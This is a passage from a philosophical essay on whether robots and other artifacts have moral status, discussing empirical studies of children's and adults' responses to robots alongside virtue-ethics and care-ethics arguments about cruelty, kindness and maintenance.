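Of the children, 54% said that it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. 98% said this about putting a person in the closet, and none said it about a broom. The researchers also applied a stricter test of moral judgement, which required a child to condemn the act, say that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and give a reason that concerned fairness or welfare. For Robovie, 31% of the children passed this test, compared with 74% for a person.

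| Share of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Robovie should get paid if it taught all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
| a person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |

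Most of the children (88%) agreed with Robovie that it was unfair to interrupt its turn in the game, but few objected to owning it. They evidently thought that something can be owned and still be treated unfairly, which the traditional division between persons and things does not allow. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% would not say yes or no, and some of these described it as something in between.

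The study gives only limited support to Darling's first step, which concerns people who know that a robot is a machine but respond to it as a living being anyway. The children knew that Robovie was a robot, but most of them believed it had feelings, and 81% rejected the suggestion that somebody at a computer was controlling it. Some of their concern may have followed from these beliefs. They were also judging what an adult had done. The researchers recorded a spoken response from at most 4% of them when it happened, though children may hesitate to contradict an adult.

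Kahn and colleagues point out another problem with earlier research on AIBO, a robot dog. In one study, 76% of children gave answers that the researchers took to mean AIBO had moral standing, compared with 86% for a living dog. But one question was whether it was all right to throw AIBO in the garbage, and a child could object to that for the same reason she would object to throwing away an expensive computer. The interviews about Robovie asked for reasons partly to avoid this confusion.

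In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 adults to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that moves like an insect, with a mallet, and measured how long each person hesitated. Some participants had watched the toy move and others had seen it lying still. About a third also read that its name was Frank, that he was friendly and easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Another third read a plainer account of an "object" that had been around the laboratory for a few months, had got out of the building last week and had behaved oddly ever since, and the rest read nothing.

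People who had read nothing hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average, those who had read about Frank for 5.4 seconds, and those who had read the plainer account for 6.1 seconds. The effect of each story only just reached statistical significance. It was clearest when the toy had been lying still, when a story raised the average hesitation from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. Movement made no significant difference overall. The researchers suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements disappointed people who expected more after reading the story.

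In this experiment, a few sentences of text had more effect than lifelike movement, even when the text didn't give the robot a name or a personality. This slightly weakens the claim that people respond to robots because robots seem alive. Stories also make people value heirlooms and Diana's dress, which nobody mistakes for living things. Perhaps the participants were merely reluctant to break an object with a history.

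The researchers have some evidence against this explanation. They used a standard questionnaire to measure participants' empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. The half who scored higher hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, and the other half for 3.6. Among those who had seen the toy lying still, participants with more empathic concern tended to hesitate longer if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't. One participant wrote of feeling sympathy for the robot because they had both been at the laboratory for only a few months.

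An informal exercise comes closer to the evidence Darling needs. In a workshop that Sweeney describes, Darling gave people small robotic dinosaurs and told them to hit or damage the robots. The participants were plainly uncomfortable, although they knew the robots could not feel pain. Together with the Hexbug experiment, this makes it likely that some adults feel something like sympathy for what they know is a machine. But the sympathy varies a good deal from person to person and depends on how the robot is introduced.

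### Does cruelty to robots carry over?

Neither the Robovie study nor the Hexbug experiment recorded how participants treated people afterwards. To test whether cruelty to robots carries over, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to abuse a lifelike robot or to do something comparable but harmless, preferably more than once, and then observe how they treat people or animals. Feeling bad about hitting a robot does not show that cruelty carries over, and might even make someone gentler the next day.

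Darling relies instead on evidence about cruelty to animals. Abuse-reporting laws in many American states recognize a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney objects that this is only a correlation. Aggressive people may be prone to harm both animals and people, without either kind of harm causing the other. Some studies have found more aggression among slaughterhouse workers, but it is also unsettled whether the work causes this.

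The Hexbug results have the same limitation. Compassionate people hesitated longer before striking the toy, which suggests that people's character affects how they treat robots. Darling's argument requires the reverse, that how people treat robots affects their character. The experiment provides no evidence of that, because nobody's character had time to change.

Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Alexis Hiniker and colleagues that bears more directly on carry-over. They found that ways of talking that children had learned and practised with artificial agents did not appear to spread to their general conversations with people. This may mean that children keep their dealings with machines separate from their dealings with people. But conversational habits are very different from cruelty, and a child who doesn't carry over the habits might still carry over cruelty.

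Sweeney concluded in 2022 that there was little evidence that allowing people to harm social robots damages society. In remarks published by the MIT Alumni Association, Darling asked what cruelty to lifelike machines does to us and said, "We don't know the answer", adding that it might make us crueller. None of this work provides good evidence for the second step of her argument, so for now it remains a plausible conjecture.

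A conjecture can justify some caution. If a child enjoys making a robot dog whimper, her parents can tell her to stop without waiting for a controlled trial, since she loses almost nothing by stopping. A law that punished adults for breaking their own property would need much better evidence. Sweeney observes that we would not ban people from decapitating teddy bears, however distasteful we found it. Waycott and colleagues think that anti-cruelty laws for robots may be excessive in a liberal society, but that there is good reason to monitor how robots influence us.

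### Which things the argument protects

Even if cruelty to robots carries over to people, Darling's argument covers few artifacts. It may protect the robot dog, which whimpers and comes when its owner calls, but not the hammer or the ring, because nobody practises cruelty by melting down a ring. It also does not protect the software agent if it only orders stock. If the same program pleaded in a frightened voice whenever the shopkeeper tried to delete it, the argument would begin to apply, although the program's goals and methods had not changed. Kant's remarks about beautiful things apply more widely, including to the ring and the painting, but they depend on a separate causal claim, that destroying such things weakens a disposition that supports morality.

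The protection also depends on there being no better way to prevent the effect. The Hexbug experiment suggests that people's sympathy for a robot depends partly on what they have read about it, so a manufacturer might weaken the link between robots and animals by presenting its robots as appliances. It could also build robots that don't whimper. Flattery, who defends the argument against most of its critics, thinks that those who accept it have some reason to avoid producing the robots they want to protect. Nobody who thought that robots themselves had a claim to good treatment would be satisfied with a recommendation to stop making them.

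The argument could even favour hitting robots. Darling has wondered whether robots might help people manage their behaviour. Suppose a clinic found that violent patients were gentler with their families if they beat a lifelike dummy once a week. Concern for people and animals, which was our reason to spare the robot, would then be a reason to supply more dummies.

Many people reject Kant's account of cruelty to animals because they think the main wrong in torturing a dog is what happens to the dog, and any later effect on the torturer's neighbours is secondary. This objection does not apply to the parallel account of the robot dog if the robot feels nothing and has no good of its own. In that case the robot is not a victim, and it is right to explain the wrong by the harm the abuser may later do to people and animals.

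But if the owner kicks her robot dog every evening for years, enjoys the whimpering, and remains as kind as ever to her children and her real dog, Darling's argument gives her no reason to stop. Anyone who still thinks there is something wrong with what she does needs another explanation, perhaps Robert Sparrow's view that such behaviour can be vicious even if it has no further consequences.

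## What virtue ethics says about cruelty and kindness to things

Someone who enjoys kicking her robot dog every evening may harm nobody, but people will still wonder what sort of person enjoys that. For virtue ethicists, this is a serious moral question. Their tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, centres on good and bad traits of character (virtues and vices), and they judge an act largely by the character it comes from. They can therefore criticize what somebody does to an object without claiming that anyone owes the object anything.

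### Hill's asphalted garden

In *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, the philosopher Thomas Hill (1983) takes this approach to things that cannot suffer. He describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a garden full of flowers and a huge old avocado tree. The man was not fond of plants and wanted more sun, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. He owned the garden, and we can suppose that nobody else lost much by its destruction, but Hill still wonders what sort of person would do this.

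Hill rejects several other explanations of this unease. He thinks that plants have no morally relevant interests, since they neither suffer nor want anything, and that appeals to God's will persuade only some people. G. E. Moore's theory that a thing could be good even in a universe with no one to enjoy it does not help either, because people who disagree about whether to fell a forest will also disagree about whether the forest has this kind of goodness. Hill compares the man with a grandson who pretends to be devoted to his grandmother for her money, then secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may violate no rights and have no bad effects, but it shows something objectionable about the grandson.

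Hill suggests that people who are indifferent to nature often lack humility. He considers the objection that this begs the question, because if humility means giving things the importance they deserve, we must first show that plants deserve any. Hill replies that, as a matter of psychology, the main obstacle to humility is self-importance, the tendency to measure everything by its relation to oneself and one's circle. To overcome it, people have to learn to care about things for their own sake, and someone who sees nature merely as a resource has probably not learned to do this.

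Hill connects indifference with ingratitude in a similar way. People commonly come to cherish what has brought them joy. They value mementos, for example, for more than the memories they prompt. Someone without this tendency may also be slow to feel grateful to people. Since most mementos are artifacts, this argument applies to a wedding ring as well as to a garden. Hill also argues that people who accept that they are natural creatures feel less need to replace natural surroundings with artificial ones, but this gives them no reason to cherish artifacts.

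Hill claims only that the connections typically hold, and he thinks it would be unfair to disparage everyone who treats nature as a resource. In a later essay, *Finding Value in Nature*, he says we can expect virtuous people to value nature for its own sake "barring special explanation". The man with the asphalt may have such an explanation, and even if he has none, it does not follow that he acted wrongly.

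### Kicking the robot dog

In February 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which a man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot hard in the side. The robot lurches and recovers its balance. Sparrow reports in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020) that the video had about 20 million views and that many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel.

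Sparrow adds three imaginary cases for readers who don't share this reaction. A man flies into a rage at a lifelike robot dog that cowers and cries, and "kills" it with a baseball bat. Another man owns a white robot butler, which he treats politely, and a black one, which he swears at and beats. In the third case, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow expects most people to find something wrong in these cases, even though the robots feel nothing and belong to their abusers.

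He explains this by saying that a vice consists partly of characteristic emotions and fantasies. Only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so the act is vicious whatever the person does afterwards. He does not want to rely on the claim that cruelty to robots carries over to people and animals. Researchers have argued for decades about whether violent games and pornography change behaviour, and he thinks both camps are too sure of themselves for that argument to persuade anyone new.

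This account gives the owner a reason to stop kicking her robot dog that Darling's argument could not. It holds that cruelty consists partly in enjoying such acts, so her enjoyment each evening is part of what is wrong with her. If the kicking were merely evidence of her cruelty, stopping would hide the cruelty without reducing it. The account gives less reason to criticize the man in the video, who was demonstrating the robot's balance and may have taken no pleasure in kicking it.

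### Why petting it shows no virtue

Sparrow then considers someone who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and speaks to it gently. He sees nothing admirable in this, although he thinks kicking the dog shows cruelty. He gives two explanations for this difference.

One is that virtue is precarious. Following Aristotle, he says there are more ways to be vicious than to be virtuous, so apparent virtue is more likely to be fake than apparent vice is to be hidden virtue. Overlooking a vice also does more damage than overlooking a virtue. We are therefore right to be suspicious of apparent virtue, especially when an act fails. People judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, even if the attempt is hopelessly incompetent. But they do not think trying to help is nearly as good as helping, and a hopeless attempt makes them doubt that the person really wanted to help.

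The comparison with attempted murder is weaker than it looks, because the would-be murderer expects to succeed, while someone who knows that the robot dog feels nothing is not trying to hurt it. He is more like a person who fantasizes about murder. If he is cruel, it is because of what he enjoys, as Sparrow argues elsewhere, and not because of what he attempts. Sparrow also admits that the precariousness of virtue shows only that kindness to robots deserves less praise, not that it deserves none.

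Sparrow reaches that stronger conclusion by appealing to practical wisdom, which Aristotle held that every virtue requires. Practical wisdom includes understanding what makes a human life good, seeing what to do in a particular situation, and knowing enough about how the world works to do it. Kindness aims at the welfare of people and other sentient creatures. A practically wise person would know that a robot has no welfare to improve, so Sparrow concludes that "kindness" to a robot is not kindness. Cruelty does not require practical wisdom, so it can be real even when it is misdirected.

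Sparrow allows two exceptions. If someone reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog, her kindness to it may be virtuous. If someone winces when she sees a robot dog kicked, she may be reacting out of concern for dogs, which would be evidence of a kind disposition. But he finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs.

An owner might pat her robot in memory of a dog that has died, just as people kiss photographs of those they miss. Nobody thinks they mistake the photograph for the person. Such a gesture can be loving without being kind, because it isn't meant to benefit anything. Sparrow's argument therefore works better for kindness than for virtue in general.

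### Coeckelbergh's reply

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, first addresses Sparrow's observation that we condemn vice faster than we praise virtue. He says that even if people do this, it may be a mistake, and perhaps they should praise kindness more, including kindness to robots. This is a fair answer to the observation, but Sparrow also argues that we have reason to be suspicious of apparent virtue, because vice does more damage if it goes unnoticed.

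Coeckelbergh next argues that vice requires knowledge too. A person who deliberately does wrong has to know how to do it and why it is wrong. If false beliefs about robots can prevent someone from being kind, they should also prevent her from being cruel. Sparrow could answer that a torturer may know a great deal about pain and still lack wisdom, because he does not understand what makes a life good.

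A harder version of this challenge is to explain why knowing that the robot feels nothing would stop a pat from being kind but not a kick from being cruel. The best answer is that cruelty includes delight in suffering, and people can delight in suffering that they only imagine. Kindness involves trying to do someone good, which requires someone who can benefit. But not all virtues require this. Compassion is largely a feeling, and readers can feel it for a character in a novel without believing that she exists. So the asymmetry may hold for only a few traits.

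Coeckelbergh also argues that people could use robots to practise kindness, as pilots practise flying in a simulator. Someone could treat a robot kindly in order to be kinder to people later, without having any illusions about the robot. Sparrow can accept that a person might become kind by practising on a robot, because he denies only that the practice is itself kindness.

Coeckelbergh also asks how much illusion rules out virtue. A person might know that a robot is a machine but wrongly believe that it is intelligent, when in fact somebody is controlling it remotely. It would be absurd to say that one false belief about a horse makes kindness to the horse worthless. Sparrow would have to say which false beliefs rule out virtue, and the natural candidate is the belief that the recipient can benefit. An owner who doesn't believe this, but thinks that "kindness leads to more kindness", is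 not under that illusion, though it is less clear that she is being kind to the robot.

Coeckelbergh's most important objection is that Sparrow's argument still depends on what robots are like. Virtue ethics seemed attractive because it focused on the agent and so avoided that question. But once Sparrow says that kindness must go to creatures that can benefit from it, the robot's properties and moral standing matter again. Coeckelbergh suspects bias, since Sparrow excludes robots on the basis of their properties while professing to look only at character. He adds that powerful people have long denied the needs of others, and that companies have an interest in selling robots as friends. He asks who gets to decide what a robot really is and, as a defender of the relational view, doubts that anyone can determine this independently of language and society.

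Sparrow relies on the claim that robots feel nothing. This shows that virtue ethics cannot tell us whom to be kind to unless we know who can benefit. It doesn't weaken his case against cruelty, because he can call kicking a robot vicious without concluding that the robot has any moral standing.

### An experiment on praise and blame

Sparrow admitted that he had not tested how many people share his intuitions. In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first experiment to test this. They analysed answers from 146 adults in the United States, recruited online. They wrote 40 short scenarios, one for each of four virtues (prudence, justice, courage and temperance) at each of ten levels of moral permissibility. In a scenario near the bottom of the scale, Grace trips up a robot that is cleaning a hallway and laughs when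 it falls. In one at the top, Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's arm.

Each participant read the four scenarios at one level, rated the person in each on 24 statements about the four virtues, and then rated how permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was. If people condemn cruelty to robots more strongly than they praise kindness, the line relating virtue to permissibility should fall steeply at the cruel end and flatten out at the kind end.

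Wang and colleagues found that an S-shaped cubic curve fit the ratings of all four virtues better than the other kinds of curve they tried, explaining 50 to 55% of the variation. Because this curve is symmetrical, they concluded that participants praised kind behaviour as much as they condemned cruel behaviour, and that the experiment did not confirm Sparrow's asymmetry.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak because every curve in the analysis depends on a scale of three questions about permissibility, and the answers to those questions hardly agreed with one another when they should have. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement, was 0.288. Its highest value is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The wording may have confused people, since it asked "how morally right/wrong" the behaviour was but offered answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

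The symmetry of the best-fitting curve is also weak evidence that praise and blame were equal, because every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point. The symmetry would show equality only if that point lay at the neutral middle of both scales, and Wang and colleagues do not report where it lies. Their test of a curve with a single bend, like the one that would represent Sparrow's asymmetry, is more useful. That curve explained almost no more of the variation than a straight line did (49.2% against 48.9% for courage). But the same people supplied both sets of ratings, so if they judged both the cruel act and the cruel person harshly, plotting one rating against the other could hide the harshness.

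Several scenarios do not isolate the treatment of robots. In one, Sam disables an industrial robot's safety limits and a worker is hurt. In others, robots cry or express gratitude, which may have led participants to think they had feelings. Sparrow's claim is about robots that feel nothing, but a participant who imagined a grateful robot would have had an ordinary reason to praise whoever rescued it.

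Even a flawless experiment would not settle the dispute, because it is about whether we should recognize virtue in people's treatment of robots. Sparrow says we should not, Coeckelbergh says perhaps we should, and either could hold that most people are mistaken. But Sparrow describes the intuition he appeals to as reasonably widely shared, and he addresses his paper mainly to those who share it. If good evidence showed that few people do, he would have to rely more on the argument from practical wisdom.

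### Robots that seem to recognize us

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) think that relationships with robots can cultivate virtues as well as vices. They argue that social robots deserve moral consideration but not rights, since robots are tools with no dignity. They explain why social robots deserve this consideration and cars do not by using social recognition theory, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others acknowledge them.

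Unlike a car, a social robot appears to acknowledge its user. Its designers make it respond to her feelings and look loyal, so that she experiences herself as its master. People in authority ordinarily have responsibilities, and their subordinates can object, but the robot never judges her, however unfit she is to command anyone. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that she will develop a sense of entitlement and become authoritarian, though they concede that there is little empirical evidence of how this happens.

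One could object that anyone with practical wisdom knows the difference between a robot and a person. They reply that people form moral habits largely without deliberating, so knowing the difference does not prevent the habits from forming. They also think practical wisdom consists partly of well-trained feeling, and is not a calculation that overrules feeling. A person who forced herself to feel nothing for a lifelike robot might damage the sympathy she needs for people.

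Cappuccio and colleagues do not require people to treat every robot gently, because they ask what the treatment does to the person. In their view, a worker whose job is to dismantle old robots, or to kick new ones to test their balance, does nothing vicious if he has never had a social relationship with them. But parents who can no longer afford to maintain their child's robot dog should take care over how she says goodbye, perhaps by holding a funeral.

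They call robots "moral patients", but they also say that our obligations need not be towards the robots, and that mistreating a robot is bad for its user. Their argument therefore supports an indirect duty, like the one Kant thought people had regarding an old horse, and does not show that anyone can wrong a robot. It also needs more evidence than Sparrow's, because it depends on how habits form. Unlike Darling, however, they would count a corrupted character as bad even if nobody else suffered from it.

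Their account also reveals a tension in the social robot business. Makers encourage customers to become attached to a robot as if it were a companion, but expect them to use it and throw it away like a tool. Making robots less lifelike would reduce the tension, but a child or a patient would be less likely to trust them. Another remedy is to encourage owners to care more about their robots, but the owners might then be unable to throw them away. Cappuccio and colleagues find neither remedy fully satisfactory.

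### Practices and habits

Coeckelbergh thinks most of this discussion focuses too much on individuals. He borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, in which people learn virtues from one another. He combines it with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's account of habit, in which a society shapes how its members move and behave without their noticing.

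A child who kicks a robot may have learned to kick from people at home or at school, and may have practised on animals and other children. Coeckelbergh would consider this history as well as the child's character. The child remains responsible, but the adults have failed too, and they can help him change by changing his surroundings. The same approach suggests that the man who beats his black robot butler learned his contempt from a society with a history of racism.

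This explains how vices form, but not which habits are vices. The same school may teach the child to kick a football, and nobody worries about that. Kicking the robot dog is worse, and the reason must have something to do with the dog's resemblance to a creature that can suffer.

### Whether the argument needs a victim

Cappuccio and colleagues concede that abusing robots would not lead to vice if people did not see them as having feelings and intentions, because the treatment would hardly seem abusive. A critic may conclude that the argument from virtue relies on robots having moral status, which it claims not to need. On this view, kicking a robot dog seems cruel only because we imagine a victim, so either the dog really is a victim and has moral status, or kicking it isn't cruel.

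But picturing a victim does not commit anyone to believing that there is one. A man who throws darts at a photograph of a colleague and savours the thought of hurting her shows malice towards her, and nobody infers that the photograph has moral status. Likewise, the man with the two butlers shows contempt for black people, not for a machine. The argument does presuppose that the colleague, black people and real dogs have moral status, but not that the photograph or the robots do.

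For the same reason, the argument cannot show that the robot dog has any moral status. The argument also makes the verdict depend on the kicker's state of mind. A toddler who kicks the robot dog as he would kick a ball is not being cruel, even if onlookers wince.

Sparrow says that it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour, but this seems too sweeping, since many people enjoy murder mysteries without taking pleasure in anyone's death. The owner might say that she finds the robot's whimpering funny because she knows it feels nothing, just as audiences laugh at a clown who falls off a ladder because they know he is unhurt. If being reminded of this would spoil her fun, then she wanted a victim, and Sparrow's criticism applies to her. Otherwise, the case against her is much weaker.

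Most artifacts do not make anyone imagine a victim, so criticism of how people treat them has to resemble Hill's. Clara can be criticized in this way because burning the masterpiece showed her indifference to beauty. Neither kind of criticism applies to a shopkeeper who deletes her software agent because she is closing the shop, since she does not imagine anyone suffering or destroy anything splendid.

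## What care ethics says about caring for things

People wash, oil, charge and mend their belongings, and they call this taking care of them. Care ethicists think caring is at the core of morality. If looking after a bicycle is caring in their sense, its owner may have a moral relationship with the bicycle as well as with her children.

Care ethics began in the 1980s with the work of Sara Ruddick, Carol Gilligan, Nel Noddings and others. It starts from the fact that everyone begins life wholly dependent on others, and that most people will be dependent again when ill or old. Other moral theories pay more attention to the rights that separate, self-sufficient adults hold against one another. *Degrees of Care* (Bennett 2023) quotes a list of claims that care ethicists tend to share: responsibilities come directly from relationships between particular people, they often aim at meeting the needs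 of someone vulnerable, and empathy is a better guide to them than abstract rules. A father who gets up for a crying baby does not first work out what rights the baby has. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, the approach at first seemed best suited to private and intimate life, but its supporters have since applied it to politics, animals and the environment.

Care ethicists disagree about whether care ethics applies to artifacts. Some think caring requires somebody who can respond to the care, while others define care to include all the work that keeps our surroundings in good repair.

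### Noddings on cats, house plants and things

Noddings (1984), in *Caring*, describes caring as a combination of attention and motivation. The carer becomes engrossed in the other person and for a time puts her energy into his projects instead of her own. On Noddings's definition, two people are in a caring relation if and only if one cares for the other and the other recognizes this. He contributes through this recognition and does not have to return the care or thank her. A baby contributes by calming down in his mother's arms, and a pupil by happily getting on with her own work. Noddings calls this reciprocity and distinguishes it from the contractual kind. Her account therefore includes infants, whom Kant's premise about wills that can bind us left out.

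Animals can take part in such relations up to a point. Noddings's cat sits on the kitchen counter in the morning, asks for milk, and purrs when Noddings strokes her. Noddings thinks that by taking in a cat, naming it and feeding it, she has acquired an obligation to it and to needy strays that turn up at her back door. She thinks she has no such obligation to rats, because she has never had a relationship with one, and she would shoot a rat if she could do it cleanly. She admits that sentiment determines where she draws this line, and that someone who had never befriended a cat might not share her obligation. But in her view nobody may inflict pain on an animal without justification, whether or not they have a relationship with it.

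Plants grow well when cared for, but Noddings suspects they would do just as well for someone who removed bugs and supplied iron without caring about them. As far as she can tell, they feel nothing in return, so what she feels for her orchids only resembles an ethical obligation. If you killed a plant she had given you, she would be displeased but would not pass ethical judgment on you.

Noddings places things outside ethics. Someone can be as absorbed in a lawn or a kitchen as in a person, but they have no feelings or point of view to attend to. Noddings calls this absorption "aesthetical caring". She says that we behave ethically "only through" things "and not toward them". Someone who repairs a neighbour's wheelchair, for instance, behaves ethically towards the neighbour.

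The robot dog is a harder case because, like Noddings's cat, it comes when its owner calls and seems to want things. On the relational view of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, this might be enough to give it moral status. But Noddings separates real responses from apparent ones. The eyes of a baby seal touch her whether or not the seal is responding to her, and she distinguishes this feeling from her obligation to an animal that recognizes her. If the robot dog feels nothing, its owner's tenderness is a response to something that only looks like recognition. Noddings's account then gives the owner no reason to think she owes the dog anything.

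### Kittay on taking up care

Eva Kittay also thinks that the recipient has to complete the care. She told Potma in a 2016 interview (*The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*) that she preferred to talk about people "taking up" care, because "receiving" it made them sound passive. In her example, a caregiver called Peggy was trying to get Kittay's disabled daughter, Sesha, to do some exercises, but Sesha paid no attention. Peggy followed Sesha's gaze and realized that she was watching a leaf fall. Kittay thinks good care means taking the other person's perspective in this way as far as possible. If the recipient never endorses what somebody did for her, it may not have been care, however kind the intention.

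According to *Art of Interspecies Care* (2025), Kittay accepts that people can care for a pet, a plant or the environment, but she gives special status to care between human beings, regardless of their abilities.

An unconscious patient cannot endorse care, but Kittay told Potma that the patient's body can still take it up. If a body can do this without awareness, it is hard to see why a plant cannot, and someone might add that an engine takes up fresh oil. The best reply is probably that a nurse who turns an unconscious patient is acting for somebody who had a point of view and may have one again, and the body takes up the care on that person's behalf. An engine that runs better after an oil change could do so only on the driver's behalf.

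Bennett argues that Noddings and Kittay demand too much of the recipient. A paranoid patient may never recognize his nurse's devotion, and Noddings herself says that in such cases caring is "only partly actualized". Bennett thinks this description is right, because care comes in degrees. Kittay requires endorsement in the hope of preventing good care from being paternalistic, but Engster (2026) argues in *Does Care Need Completing?* that her way of separating care from paternalism runs into serious problems.

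These criticisms concern people who may disagree with their carers, and nobody can be paternalistic towards a hammer. If Bennett is right, we cannot deny that oiling a hammer is care just because the hammer does not recognize it. But we would still need a reason to think the oil is good for the hammer.

### Brelje on whales, corporations and tomatoes

*More than Humans* (Brelje, 2023) argues that Noddings and Kittay are wrong to limit the moral community of care to human beings. Brelje thinks ethically meaningful reciprocity is possible in some relationships between humans and non-humans, and that some non-humans can assent to what their carers do. She also distinguishes being human, a biological category, from being a person, a moral or legal status. She mentions whales and dolphins as moral persons, and chimpanzees and corporations as legal ones.

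Of these, only corporations could count as artifacts, since people set them up for a purpose. But legal personality does not give a corporation moral status, and if a corporation responds to good treatment, it does so through employees who have feelings. We can therefore learn little from corporations about hammers or robot dogs.

Brelje's dissertation, *Caring for Plants* (2023), extends care ethics to bonsai, tomato plants and giant sequoias. Her grounds are that the carer values the plant and feels affection for it, the two depend on and respond to each other, and there are conditions under which the plant succeeds.

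Brelje's three cases are all living things, but an enthusiast's old car seems to have similar features. The enthusiast prizes the car and is fond of it. It needs her to maintain it, and she needs it to get to work. It runs more smoothly when she adjusts the carburettor, and it can clearly run well or badly. Brelje could exclude the car by saying that running well is good only for the driver, whereas growing well is good for the tomato plant. She would then be claiming that the plant has a good of its own and the car does not, and she would have to defend this against Basl's argument that trees and hammers are alike in this respect.

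### Maintaining our world

Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto gave a much wider definition of care in 1990. It covers all the work by which people "maintain, continue and repair" their world, with the aim of making that world as good a place to live as they can (quoted in *Cultivating Attention to Fragility*, a 2024 chapter by the sociologists Jérôme Denis and David Pontille). May (2024) points out in *Care and the non-human* that this world includes more than human beings.

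Tronto later divided care into four phases. Somebody notices a need, somebody takes responsibility for meeting it, somebody does the work, and somebody observes the response. Bennett quotes a 2013 passage in which Tronto lists a "thing" among the possible recipients of care and allows other people to judge the result if the recipient cannot respond. Repairing a hammer fits this description. The owner notices that the head is loose, decides to fix it, drives in a wedge, and tries the hammer on a nail.

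But Fisher and Tronto also include a purpose in their definition of care. We repair our world so that we can live in it well. Mending a roof counts as care, and it benefits the people who sleep under it. One could accept this definition and still think that no artifact has moral status, because the definition does not require anyone to maintain a thing for its own sake.

Their statement of purpose also helps people decide what to stop maintaining. Gammon (2025), in *Environmental Technology and the Absence of Maintenance*, discusses Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims's warning that keeping existing infrastructure going could threaten human survival. Henke and Sims recommend "reflexive repair", in which people keep asking what their repairs perpetuate. Engineers who skilfully keep an old coal-fired power station running may be helping to make the world harder to live in.

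María Puig de la Bellacasa's *Matters of Care* (2017) is less centred on human needs. She treats care as work, feeling, and an ethical and political commitment, and discusses what it means to care for soil. She revises Fisher and Tronto's definition so that the purpose of care is for all, not only "us", to live as well as possible. This includes earthworms and fungi, which can live well or badly. It gives less reason to include a spade, which can help them live well but has no life of its own to improve.

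### Looking for insects in a wooden carving

In *The Care of Things*, Denis and Pontille (2025) study people whose work is to make objects last. *Conserver, entretenir, réparer*, Colmellere's (2023) review of the 2022 French edition, describes several of their cases, including photocopiers, signs in the Paris metro, and the collections of the Musée du quai Branly.

Suppose a museum has to find out whether insects have damaged a wooden carving. The maintainer inspects its surface and hollows closely for small changes and traces, then steps back to look for traces in its immediate surroundings. She combines what she finds with what people already know about the carving's material and history. Denis and Pontille compare this to the way a detective uses clues. If looking is not enough, she may examine a sample of the wood under a microscope. From all this she works out what has happened to the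 carving and what treatment it needs.

The treatment might be to restore the carving or to change the conditions around it to slow its decay. Restorers have to think about authenticity and integrity, and their best work leaves no visible trace. Looking after an object can come close to damaging it, because taking a sample removes some of the wood the maintainer is trying to save, and replacing a rotten part removes some of the original. Denis and Pontille therefore emphasize tact and describe maintenance as a kind of "material diplomacy" in which people look for compromises and accept that things wear out.

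Colmellere reports that the maintainers in all these cases feel they have obligations regarding the objects. In the museum, they feel obliged to make the carving last without turning it into something else. Such obligations do not always come from a job. Amateurs secretly repaired the clock in the Panthéon in Paris, and scientists kept a space probe working after its mission had ended.

These people clearly feel obliged to do something about the objects, but the strength of that feeling does not show to whom they owe it. For example, if the maintainer finds beetle larvae eating the carving, she will probably have them killed, even though the wood is their food. If anything that feels nothing has a good of its own, a living larva is a stronger candidate than a carving. She protects the carving anyway, presumably because of its history, its beauty and what it means to people.

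Someone could reply that the carving also has a claim, which outweighs that of the larvae. We would then need to know what the carving itself could lose. Hoły-Łuczaj would say that it could permanently lose its integrity, but this describes the damage without showing that it is bad for the carving.

### What "caring for a machine" can mean

The museum's maintainer works on the carving, is perhaps fond of it, and may believe she is acting for its sake. "Caring for a machine" can mean any of these three things.

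A photocopier technician who takes a machine apart, cleans it and puts it back together is caring for it in the sense of working on it. He can do this well even if he dislikes photocopiers. A woman who keeps her late father's car in the garage but never drives or services it is attached to the car without working on it. *Relating to Things* (Wiltse, 2020) mentions a child's beloved blanket and a first bicycle as everyday examples of objects people are attached to. Acting for a machine's sake means doing what is good for it because it is good for it. People can act for someone's sake without being attached to them, as a nurse does for a patient she cannot stand.

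Maintaining a machine does not show that it has moral status, because people can do the same work for any purpose. A burglar, for example, may maintain his crowbar for use in break-ins.

When someone is attached to a thing, other people have reasons to be careful with it, but they owe this care to the person who is attached. Noddings discusses a man who cares deeply about a plant that doesn't interest her. She thinks that if her carelessness shocks him, she is obliged to listen to him, because what matters to him concerns her.

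Caring for a machine could bear on its moral status only if the carer acts for the machine's sake and the machine has a good of its own. Someone who waters a plastic plant because she thinks it is alive means to act for its sake, but she does it no good. Care ethicists discuss at length how to attend to another being's good, but this does not tell us which beings have one. If Basl is right that hammers have teleological interests, someone could oil a hammer for its own sake. Noddings would still object that the hammer cannot feel or recognize the benefit.

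This also explains why maintenance can seem so much like caring for a person. A technician or restorer attends patiently to one particular object and adapts her work to its condition, much as Noddings's carer does with a child. But the attention is something she does, and she can be just as patient if the object gains nothing from it.

### Robots that seem to give something back

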